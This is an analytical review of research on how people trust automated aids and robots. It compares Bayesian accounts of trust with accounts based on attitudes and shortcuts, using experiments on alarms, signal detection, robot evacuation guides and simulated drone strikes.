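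Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, analyzed when a user benefits from judging a machine's advice case by case. (The newest work they cite dates from 1988, so the analysis is probably much older than 2013.) They imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time on her own. She considers each piece of advice and accepts half, but can't tell good advice from bad. When she rejects advice, she has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 55%, which is lower than if she had always accepted the advice (70%) or ignored the aid (60%).

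If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and only 30% of the bad, her accuracy rises to 66%. That is better than working alone but worse than accepting everything. To beat both, she has to be better at telling good advice from bad. In another of their examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user reaches 68% accuracy by accepting 90% of its good advice and 10% of its bad advice. Danger cues can help an operator make this distinction when they correlate with actual danger. When they don't, an operator who weighs every report against how dangerous the street looks may do worse than one who ignores the street's appearance.

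Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998) later proposed a model in which a user's trust in a decision aid is their estimate of how likely the aid is to be right in the situation at hand. This is close to trust in the decision, and it suggests that a single figure for trust in the machine averages over situations that an operator would do better to judge separately.

### How closely people follow the rule

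The most favourable evidence comes from Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*. In a preliminary laboratory experiment, participants did a tracking task while also responding to warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged accurate tracking and fast responses. The researchers varied the warnings' predictive value, meaning the proportion that were true. Responses were fast when most warnings were true and mostly slow when few were. At middle-to-low values, they fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal given the task's costs and benefits.

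One would expect these two clusters if people were near a threshold and either stopped tracking at once or carried on. A gradual loss of trust would more likely have slowed every response a little. However, the experiment directly varied the predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are true and the end product of Bayes' rule. It therefore shows that people can respond sensibly to this share, but not that they can work it out from the look of a scene and the accuracy of a machine.

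Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, also gave people a picture to judge for themselves. Sixty students in Israel saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and had to decide whether it contained a 3, which stood for a threat. In some blocks, a red "threat" or green "no threat" cue appeared before the picture. Half of the pictures contained a 3, so the correct prior was 0.5. A correct answer won 10 points, and either kind of mistake lost 10. The researchers varied how often the red and green cues were right, between 75% and 95% of the time.

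The students gave the cues too little weight. A measure called d′ shows how well someone tells signals from noise, with zero meaning pure guessing. In the groups with the better cues, students who had both the cue and the picture reached a d′ of 2.39 in the final block. They would have reached 3.03 by ignoring the picture and copying the cue. A Bayesian using both would have reached at least 3.03, since the picture can only add information.

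Compliance did not depend on how often the green cue was right, in line with Meyer's analysis. But reliance depended on how often the red cue was right, which should have been irrelevant. When only 75% of red cues were correct, students did not rely on green cues at all, even though 90% of those were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms and stop relying on a machine as soon as they lose trust in any part of it. The effect was no weaker in the second block with cues than in the first, although students received feedback after every trial. This makes it less likely that they treated false alarms as a sign of a poor machine because they were unsure how good the green cues were, which the Bayesian account could partly justify.

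People may give a useful machine too little weight, but they may also give a useless one too much, as in Meyer's 2001 experiment with an on-off indicator. A worthless warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no effect. The abstract of *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports that participants partly adjusted to the validity of the warnings but kept responding to worthless ones until the end. These were especially hard to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information participants were judging.

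Douer and Meyer's results fit the account better. In two experiments, they compared people's decisions with a model that assumes perfect rationality and perfect knowledge of the machine. The model predicts how much of the final choice will come from the human rather than the machine, and its predictions correlated strongly with what people did. The exception was that people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine relied on it less than they should have.

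### Hit rates or predictive values

Du and colleagues tested whether it matters if people are told a machine's hit rate or its predictive value. It would hardly matter to people who also knew the base rate and could easily apply Bayes' rule. Sixty students at the University of Michigan used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level and also looked for a person in the drones' photographs. They could see only one display at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it found a person and otherwise stayed silent.

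Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one. One group learned the detectors' predictive values, a second learned their overall accuracy, and a third learned their hit rates and correct-rejection rates (the shares of harmless scenes for which the detectors gave no alarm). The table shows the average score per trial for both tasks and reliance, which is the share of trials without an alarm on which a student neither reported a threat nor checked the photographs.

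| What students learned | Figures for the weaker detector | Reliance, weaker / better detector | Total score, weaker / better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alarms right, 92% of silences right | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

Students who learned the predictive values relied on the detector far more and had higher total scores than those who learned the hit and correct-rejection rates. Their extra points came from the tracking task, because they spent less time checking photographs. The type of information did not significantly affect threat detection, compliance or trust ratings. However, students rated their trust in the detector as a whole, so the study does not show whether better figures would improve trust in a single decision.

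The result suggests that people struggle to work out predictive values from hit rates, and Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people neglected base rates or confused the two kinds of figure. But this experiment is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it appears. The researchers did not tell the students that a person appeared in 30% of trials, which they needed to know to calculate that the weaker detector's alarms were right 54% of the time. Even a perfect Bayesian would have had to estimate that base rate from experience. The students who learned only the overall accuracy could not have calculated the predictive values either, yet they too scored higher than the group with the hit rates, perhaps because a single figure was easier to use.

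Du and colleagues also treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so that students who knew that 92% of silences were right should have relied on about 92% of them. Under the cost threshold, however, the ideal rate is close to either 100% or zero, depending on the points at stake. Silent trials look much alike until a student opens the photographs, so whichever response is better on one is better on all of them. The students who knew the predictive values may therefore have been further from the ideal than the researchers thought.

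### Description or standard

The Bayesian account sets a standard for trust that does not depend on how people behave. If the prior and the machine's accuracy are correct and the two sources are conditionally independent, the posterior is the level of trust that the decision deserves. If people in an experiment fail to reach that level, the result is evidence about the people, not against the standard. The standard can still give the wrong level of trust if its inputs are wrong, for example because of a mistaken belief about which streets hold bombs.

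The Bayesian account of how operators behave has stronger and weaker versions. In the weakest, trust only has to move in the direction Bayes' rule requires, up when cues and report agree and down when they conflict. The convoy experiment supports this well, but people who had never considered a probability could produce the same result. In the strong version, cues and machine accuracy add in log-odds and each receives its full weight. The convoy experiment could not test this, and Wiczorek and colleagues' students fell far short of it, although their task had a known base rate, equal costs and constant feedback. An intermediate version, in which people consider the right things but give some of them the wrong weight, fits the evidence best. It is also harder to refute, because a researcher can always adjust the weights to suit the data.

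None of these versions explains where an operator's belief about the machine comes from. Two soldiers in the tidy street might agree that the prior is 0.10, but one thinks the robot is 70% accurate and the other thinks it is 95% accurate. After reading the same "threat" report, the first should put the probability of a threat at 0.21 and the second at 0.68. Participants in the convoy experiment had to bring their own belief about the machine's accuracy, and Bayes' rule cannot explain why one person's belief would differ from another's.

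## Attitudes, mental models and feelings as sources of trust

An operator's belief about a machine's accuracy may come from expectations and feelings she already had about machines in general. Many psychologists think these attitudes are fairly stable and largely determine how much weight she gives a machine's report. On this view, a soldier who doubts a "threat" message in a tidy street may be reacting as she usually does to robots, without estimating how likely the message is to be right.

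### Analytic, analogical and affective routes

Lee and See describe three routes by which people come to trust a machine. On the analytic route, the operator reasons about what the machine has done, how it works and what she could gain or lose by using it. Bayesian calculation is an extreme form of this reasoning. Lee and See accept such calculations as a useful standard for trust but doubt that trust develops this way, since even experts seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative.

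The analogical route takes less effort. The operator puts the machine in a category and gives it the trust the category usually deserves, much as people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job. Reputation works in a similar way. Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

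Trust formed through the affective route is an emotional response to a machine that meets or violates the operator's expectations. Lee and See consider this route the most important of the three. They argue that emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse, and that trust affects which information people notice and how they interpret it.

Much of their evidence for this comes from outside automation. In one gambling task, healthy people sweated slightly before risky choices and began to avoid them before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex kept responding to immediate prospects and neglected long-term consequences.

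The gambling results show that feelings can guide decisions, but they are consistent with the Bayesian account as a description of the level of trust people reach. The healthy players' unease came from their losses, so it followed the odds. A soldier might likewise feel uneasy about "threat" reports in tidy streets because earlier ones were wrong, and reach roughly the right level of trust without calculating anything. Feelings are evidence against the Bayesian account only when they come from something unrelated to whether the report is true.

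### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, also called *Trust in automation*, covers 127 studies from 101 papers and divides trust into three layers according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy or frightened the operator is. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the machine, including from experience of using it.

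According to Lee and See, predispositions matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and matter less as a relationship develops. Predispositions therefore probably mattered more than usual in the convoy experiment, which gave participants no feedback.

Lee and See also write that individual differences affect both a person's initial trust and how she interprets new information. Bayes' rule has to start from some belief about the machine, so it easily allows for differences in initial trust. Differences in interpretation could violate the rule, though, if they lead two people with the same beliefs to draw different conclusions from the same report.

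Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that measured complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's capability, but they say that this needs more research.

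### The perfect automation schema

A schema is a set of expectations that a person applies to a whole class of things. Someone with a perfect automation schema expects machines to be nearly flawless. This implies that they will lose more trust in a machine after an error than they would in a human colleague, because people expect other people to make mistakes.

*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) cites a 2016 experiment that fits this prediction. Participants had to continue a pattern of digits with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. They trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest when the advice became less reliable.

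A steep fall in trust after one error can follow from Bayes' rule, so it isn't necessarily an overreaction. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine is flawless and a 10% chance that it is only 60% accurate. She expects it to be right 96% of the time (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6). A single undoubted error rules out flawlessness, so her estimate drops to 60%. A second operator also expects 96%, but as firmly as if she had seen 24 correct decisions out of 25. After one more error, her estimate drops only to 24 out of 26, or about 92%.

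Both operators update correctly, but they start with different beliefs about what is possible. The first operator's belief is a fair model of the all-or-none thinking that forms half of the schema. To show that the schema distorts reasoning, researchers would have to measure these initial beliefs and find that trust fell further than those beliefs justify.

In experiments for the US Air Force with 204 people in person and 953 online, Alarcon compared trust in human and robot partners. Participants lent money to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then paid some of it back. The partner was reliable at first but returned only half of the loan in the third and fourth rounds. In one condition, the partner performed badly, a failure of ability. In another, it earned enough to repay the money but kept it, a failure of integrity. In a third, it mostly collected boxes whose earnings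 it could not share, a failure of benevolence, or concern for the other person's interests.

In the laboratory, failures of ability and benevolence reduced the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than the human's. Failures of integrity affected both about equally, and the amount of money participants risked did not depend on the type of partner. But in the online version, overall trustworthiness declined more for the human. Alarcon's summary that people are biased against robots oversimplifies these results.

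All-or-none thinking predicted a steeper fall in the robot's perceived benevolence. Alarcon's discussion section also lists ability, but the results section reports this effect only for benevolence. An effect on benevolence is hard to reconcile with a schema about flawless performance, which should mainly affect judgements of ability. The convoy experiment raises a similar problem, since all-or-none thinkers trusted the robot less even though nobody told them it had made errors. They may have counted decisions that didn't match the scene as errors, or they may have been suspicious of robots from the start.

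### Machines as tools and as teammates

A mental model is an operator's working idea of what a machine is and how it reaches its decisions. An operator who thinks of a robot as a tool will probably care mostly about whether it works, while one who thinks of it as a teammate will probably also care about its apparent intentions and loyalties.

Alarcon describes two theories of how far people treat machines like other people. According to the first, "computers as social actors", people apply social rules to machines without thinking. Participants in experiments were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, but said afterwards that computers have no feelings. According to the second, the unique-agent hypothesis, people judge machines differently from humans, depending on the machine's characteristics.

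Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, expects trust in machines to become more like trust in people as machines become more intelligent. He suggests that users will judge machines by qualities such as care, fairness and loyalty as well as reliability, and will therefore disagree more about which ones to trust. He has no data to test this hypothesis.

In *Individual differences in trust in autonomous robots*, Matthews, Lin and colleagues (2019) looked for the two mental models in people's answers to written scenarios. They introduced the RoTA scale, which the convoy experiment later used. In the scale's physical scenarios, the robot might detect traces of explosives or find people in a building by their body heat. In the psychological ones, it might infer aggression from a face or anxiety from a voice.

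After each scenario, participants used an eight-point scale to rate how far the robot was making a psychological judgement, how confident they were that its analysis was correct, and how likely they were to act on its recommendation. They trusted the physical analyses more than the psychological ones. A factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, separated the two kinds of scenario, although trust in one was correlated with trust in the other.

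People with a stronger perfect automation schema trusted both kinds of judgement more. Negative attitudes to robots predicted lower trust in the psychological judgements, even after the researchers controlled for the schema. The researchers concluded that people mostly see robots as tools, but that their attitudes to robots as teammates also matter when a robot judges people.

A simpler explanation is that people thought robots were better at finding explosives than at reading emotions, which would be a reasonable belief about accuracy. Those who disliked robots may have especially doubted that a robot could understand people. If so, their attitudes affected trust by changing how accurate they expected the robot to be, which is consistent with the Bayesian account.

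The scale is also weak evidence for two mental models. The paper presents the scale as a measure of the mental model, but the HRI Scale Database gave it no credit for capturing what it is meant to measure, and an overall score of 38%. The factor analysis used only the ratings of confidence, so it shows that people's confidence varied in two partly separate ways, but not how they pictured the robot. The paper doesn't print the scenarios, so it is hard to check whether the physical analyses were just more plausible. The convoy experiment found no such overall advantage for physical explanations.

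### Trust after an error or a deliberate choice

An operator may lose trust in a partner because it is incompetent or because it has different priorities. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), separated these two causes in a simulated military mission. They analysed data from 44 students, most of them Dutch. Half were partnered with a virtual soldier and half with a four-legged virtual robot. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the robot, while participants in the soldier condition met the person who controlled their partner.

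The partner led each student through a forest or village, using a sensor to avoid explosives. Its first instruction led them safely past an explosive, but after its second, one exploded a few metres ahead. The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error condition, it admitted it had advised the student badly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the choice condition, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged the danger to the student. Each student did two missions with the same type of partner, one with each explanation.

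Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The table gives the averages for both types of partner together.

| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
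| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed an error, its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels. When it said it had made a choice, its perceived benevolence fell further and its perceived integrity hardly changed. Students also liked the partner less after it said this, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

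These ratings did not differ detectably between the two types of partner, which counts against the idea that people judge a robot by its performance and a human by its intentions. But with only 22 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The two partners also behaved alike, and the soldier scored only 2.71 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.20 for the robot. Kox and colleagues suggest that a physical robot might have made the contrast clearer.

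The drop in perceived benevolence may have been a reasonable response to the evidence rather than an emotional reaction that overrode it. A partner that knowingly leads people into danger to save time gives advice that depends on more than their safety. The students had learned that its instructions were a less reliable guide to where the explosives were, which a Bayesian would also take into account.

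The recovery in the ability rating is harder to explain, because a partner that admits its sensor is too weak to detect an explosive has given a good reason to expect more misses. Yet the rating rose from 2.4 to 3.0. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to be less effective at restoring this rating. They suggest that it may have worked as an apology, or that students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. Perhaps students had also feared a worse fault than a weak sensor.

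However, no group continued without an explanation, so ability may have recovered because nothing else exploded. It also rose after the choice explanation. Time alone cannot explain why benevolence differed between the two explanations.

### Whether attitudes are a true rival to Bayesian reasoning

Attitudes are compatible with the Bayesian account if they only affect how accurate an operator thinks a machine is. They then explain where her likelihood ratio comes from, which Bayes' rule doesn't specify, and she can still combine it correctly with the danger cues. In 2026 research consistent with this interpretation, people's propensity to trust predicted their prior beliefs about a machine's accuracy.

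Attitudes would be a true rival if they still changed the weight of a report among people who agreed about the machine's accuracy. A weight w can be added to the rule to represent this:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio

A Bayesian always gives the robot's report a weight (w) of 1. Suppose three soldiers all know that the robot is 85% accurate and that tidy streets have a 0.10 probability of a threat. If the robot reports a threat, the soldier with a w of 1 should be 0.39 confident that there is one. A soldier who dislikes robots and has a w of 0.5 would have a confidence of 0.21, and an enthusiast with a w of 1.5 would have a confidence of 0.60.

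Researchers cannot infer this weight from a single rating, because a soldier who gives full weight to a robot she thinks is 70% accurate also arrives at 0.21. They would have to tell participants the robot's accuracy and then check that participants believed it, for instance by asking how many of its next 100 reports would be right. The question should be about the kind of scene on the screen, since someone may accept that a robot is 85% accurate overall but reasonably expect it to do worse in crowded streets. If people who gave the same answer still weighted reports differently according to their attitudes, the Bayesian account would be wrong about them.

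Attitudes might also change how much weight operators give to danger cues. If an enthusiast hardly looks at the street, the gap in log-odds between her and a sceptic will vary from street to street, contrary to Bayes' rule.

To test the role of feelings, researchers need to change them without giving any information about the robot or the town, for example by showing some participants a frightening film beforehand. Anxiety might make a threat seem more likely, which would raise trust in "threat" reports and lower trust in "safe" ones. This would still be compatible with Bayes' rule if the two changes, measured in log-odds, cancelled out.

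If the film lowered trust in both kinds of report, the sum would fall. Participants might then believe that the robot was less accurate, so researchers would also have to ask them how accurate they thought it was. If their estimates had not changed, the feeling would have lowered their trust without changing their beliefs. Even then, some participants might use a low trust rating to express dislike of the robot rather than doubt about its report. Asking them to bet money on each report would help distinguish dislike from doubt.

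## Shortcuts: following, ignoring or matching the machine

An operator who is busy or frightened may use a shortcut, a simple rule for what to do, instead of weighing the machine's report together with the scene. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, start from the view that people facing uncertainty hardly ever decide by pure calculation and mostly rely on such rules.

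### Four rules and what they predict

An operator who always follows the machine shows the purest form of automation bias, accepting its report whether or not it matches the cues on the street. One who always ignores the machine judges by those cues alone, so she agrees with its report only when it matches them. Probability matching means accepting reports as often as they are right, regardless of the scene. For example, an operator would accept 85% of the reports from a machine that is 85% accurate. The fourth rule is to check closely when checking takes little effort and to use one of the other rules when it doesn't.

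The table shows how often an operator using each rule would accept the reports of an 85% accurate machine in the tidy and derelict streets, where the probability of a threat is 0.10 and 0.90 respectively. The row for checking assumes she checks every report and always finds the truth.

| Rule | Accepts reports that match the cues | Accepts reports that contradict the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 100% | 100% |
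| Always ignore | 100% | 0% |
| Probability matching | 85% | 85% |
| Check every report | 98% | 39% |
| Bayesian, both mistakes equally bad | 100% | 0% |

In these streets, someone who ignores the machine makes the same choices as a Bayesian. Their choices differ in the run-down street, where the cues don't help and a Bayesian follows the machine. Their confidence also differs, because only the Bayesian becomes surer when the machine agrees with her.

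A mixture of rules is harder to detect. Suppose half of the participants in the convoy experiment always followed the robot and rated every decision 4 out of 5, while the other half judged each decision by the street and gave matches a 4 and mismatches a 1. The group would average 4 for matches and 2.5 for mismatches, close to what Lin and colleagues reported, even though no participant had weighed the robot's decision against the signs of danger.

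### Alarms that operators could not check

Manzey and colleagues looked at individuals as well as averages. In four experiments, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of finished product and showed a red light for a faulty one and a green light for a good one. It caught 80% of the faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct.

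Participants gained two points for a correct response and lost two for a wrong one. They also ordered chemicals by doing sums, earning 1.5 points for each correct order. They practised with feedback and then saw a table of the alarm system's exact record, so they had good information about its predictive value.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check a light. The best they could do was to respond to every alarm if more than half were right and to none if fewer than half were. If a share p of the alarms are right and someone responds to a random share q of them, the proportion of correct responses is

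pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When 30% of alarms are right, a person who responds to a random 30% of them is correct 58% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be correct 70% of the time.

When 70% or 90% of the alarms were right, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them. When 50% or fewer were right, the average response rates looked like almost ideal probability matching, but individual students used quite different strategies. Of these 35 students, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three responded to nearly all, and the other 16 responded to some and ignored others.

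Even these 16 tended to respond more often than matching would require, for instance to 66% of alarms when half were right. Seven of them were in that group, where the formula gives 50% correct answers at any response rate, so mixing did not reduce the number they could expect to get right. The clear errors came from the nine students who mixed their responses when most alarms were false, though the three who obeyed nearly every alarm cannot all have been maximising their points either. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students who mixed were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and so compromised. They also cite a 1995 study in which most people used something like matching and only about a tenth responded to all alarms or none, so the habit may be more common than this experiment suggests.

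Reliance on green lights depended on how often they were right, and the number of false alarms made no visible difference. This result fits Meyer's analysis of warnings better than it fits the digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, in which false alarms reduced reliance too.

### Alarms that operators could check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Checking was the main response in every group except the one with 90% correct alarms. Even when 90% of alarms were false, no student ignored all of them. The researchers had expected people to check most when half of the alarms were right, and rarely when nearly all were right or nearly all were wrong.

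Under the experiment's scoring, much of this checking lost more points than it gained. In the first experiment, students with the less reliable alarms completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, so eight seconds of ordering earned roughly one point. When 10% of alarms are right, ignoring an alarm earns 1.6 points on average and checking it earns 2. The check therefore gains 0.4 points but loses more than twice that in missed orders. When half of the alarms are right, a check gains 2 points and is well worth the time.

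The students were also inconsistent. They often accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of missing a fault, although both mistakes carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that a miss may feel worse than a false alarm in a chemical plant, even a simulated one, or that people may find it easier to excuse a mistake they made by obeying a machine than one they made by ignoring it. The first explanation is compatible with Bayesian reasoning about the consequences of each mistake, while the second is a bias towards the machine.

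The researchers then increased the time each check took to about 14 seconds for a new group of 60 students. These students checked slightly less, but the pattern stayed the same. When a check takes that long, it is barely worthwhile even if half of the alarms are right, so a rule of checking only when it is quick describes these students poorly.

A heavier workload had more effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the shorter check but also had to do a third task at the same time. They ignored most alarms when 10% were right and obeyed most when 70% were right. They mainly checked only when 30% or 50% were right. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share that students checked rose from about zero to 40% in the second experiment, but only to about 9% with the third task. The extra load did push people towards shortcuts, as this account predicts,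 but they mostly chose the shortcut that suited how often the alarms were right.

People can also appear indifferent to a machine's errors because the errors have no consequences for them. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, gave each of 60 students one of four alarm systems. All four were equally good at telling signals from noise, but they ranged from few hits and few false alarms to many of both. Students responded to about 97% of alarms, whichever system they had. Responding only meant switching windows to look at a cart, which took a moment away from another task, so it was sensible to always respond. Zuniga and colleagues attributed the result to the lack of a real penalty.

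### Aided detection compared with the statistical optimum

Operators in the chemical plant had no evidence of their own until they checked, and then they had perfect evidence. A soldier in a street has imperfect evidence, as did the participants in three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. Bartlett and McCarley analysed data from 108 people in Australia, who judged whether images of random coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour made up only about 52% of each image. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, which gave its answer before the image appeared. They knew the aid was 93% accurate and received feedback after every image. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

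To judge how well people used the aid, Bartlett and McCarley first measured how well each person did alone. They treated "orange" as the signal and calculated

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Working alone in the first experiment, participants had an average hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. The aid had a d′ of 3.0.

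Each strategy implies a d′ that the person and the aid should reach together. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, their joint hit rate is the average of 0.82 and the aid's 0.93, and their false-alarm rate is the average of 0.14 and 0.07, which gives a d′ of 2.42. The statistical optimum, which requires the aid's strength ratings and independent errors, is the square root of 2.0² + 3.0², or 3.60. The middle column of the table gives these predictions for someone with the average rates above. The last column gives the average difference between predicted and actual performance across all three experiments, based on each person's own figures.

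| Strategy | Predicted d′ | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, weighted by quality | 3.60 | 1.00 |
| Average both sets of evidence equally | 3.53 | 0.92 |
| Require less evidence of orange after "orange" and more after "blue", by the Bayesian amount | 3.26 | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 3.11 | 0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is better | 3.00 | 0.29 |
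| In a disagreement, side with the aid 93% of the time | 2.90 | 0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.42 | −0.27 |

The aid raised d′ by 0.54 on average, but participants would have done better still by copying it and ignoring the images. They gained no detectable benefit from the strength ratings. People in this task gave too little weight to a good aid, which is the reverse of automation bias.

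Performance came closest to that expected from probability matching, which here means siding with the aid in 93% of disagreements. But someone using that strategy would answer "orange" almost every time the aid did, and participants leaned towards the aid's answer much less than that, so their performance does not mean they were matching. Two other descriptions fitted the data about equally well. In one, people settled disagreements at random, each with their own fixed rate of deferring to the aid, and these rates were spread evenly from never to always. In the other, people required less evidence for the answer the aid gave, but adjusted only about half as much as they should have.

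Bartlett and McCarley prefer the second description because it attributes a consistent tendency to people. If they are right, participants combined the two sources but gave the aid about half its proper weight in log-odds, as though it were 78% accurate instead of 93%. This underweighting is hard to justify on the Bayesian account, since participants knew the aid's accuracy, had constant feedback and faced equal penalties. Still, it is a different failing from using a shortcut. The two descriptions also make different predictions. A person who defers at random will overrule the aid equally often whether or not she is sure of her own judgment, while one who combines the evidence will overrule it mainly when she is sure.

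Later work at the same university found similar inefficiency. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* extended the finding to security screening. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, compared aids of different quality and found that people came closer to the optimum with worse aids. This doesn't reflect greater skill, because the best response to a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it.

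### A robot guide in a simulated fire

Elsewhere, people have followed machines they had good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a conference room, then staged an emergency. In the main experiment, the robot had just guided half of the 26 participants badly. According to Georgia Tech's 2016 account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice.

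While each participant sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot was outside the room, lit in red and labeled "Emergency Guide Robot." It pointed to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 participants followed it instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

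Robinette and colleagues had expected people to distrust the robot after its earlier mistakes, as participants had in simulations without a realistic emergency. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

The researchers also tested other kinds of robot failure on small additional groups, bringing the total to 42 participants. Robinette told R&D World that 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. An experimenter had told some of these people that the robot was broken. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still did not leave the way they had come in.

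The participants may not have believed the fire was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers raised, including that people felt no real danger, were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The last explanation is hard to dismiss because the experiment began with an instruction to follow the robot.

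In a later study, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm went off without warning during an experiment with 112 people. About 95% followed a robot to a farther, less familiar exit. The tendency to follow therefore looks robust, but these people were also in an experiment with a robot, so they may have followed it out of politeness or obedience.

### Random disagreement before a simulated missile strike

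Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how often people give up their own judgement when a machine randomly contradicts it. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, but never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

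The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, with a human-like robot either physically present or projected on a screen. The second had 423 participants online and compared three virtual robots, from a talking humanoid to a plain machine that displayed text.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
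| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them, so second thoughts alone cannot explain the reversals. The robot's appearance mattered little, with online reversal rates for the three robots ranging from 65.1% to 68.9%. Its physical presence had no detectable effect on decisions.

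Participants who gave way to the robot had been less confident in their first answer. In the laboratory, they had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. The online figures were almost the same. This suggests that people weigh the robot's answer against their own evidence rather than deferring blindly or at random. But the averages combine different people, so some of the gap may exist because confident people are also stubborn.

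Holbrook and colleagues also report that people changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. The laboratory figures support this. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot later disagreed, people changed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 62% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones. This is the opposite of what the paper's regression shows, and it is not clear why.

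People sometimes resist a machine's advice on lethal force. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers on military ethics, many participants doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. But they were judging a moral dilemma rather than a picture they only partly remembered, and people who defer to a machine may not report doing so.

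### When following the machine is rational

A Bayesian can reply that operators are often right to follow a machine against their own view. Their view may rest on weak evidence, or wrongly rejecting the machine's report could do so much harm that it makes sense to act on it even when it is unlikely to be true.

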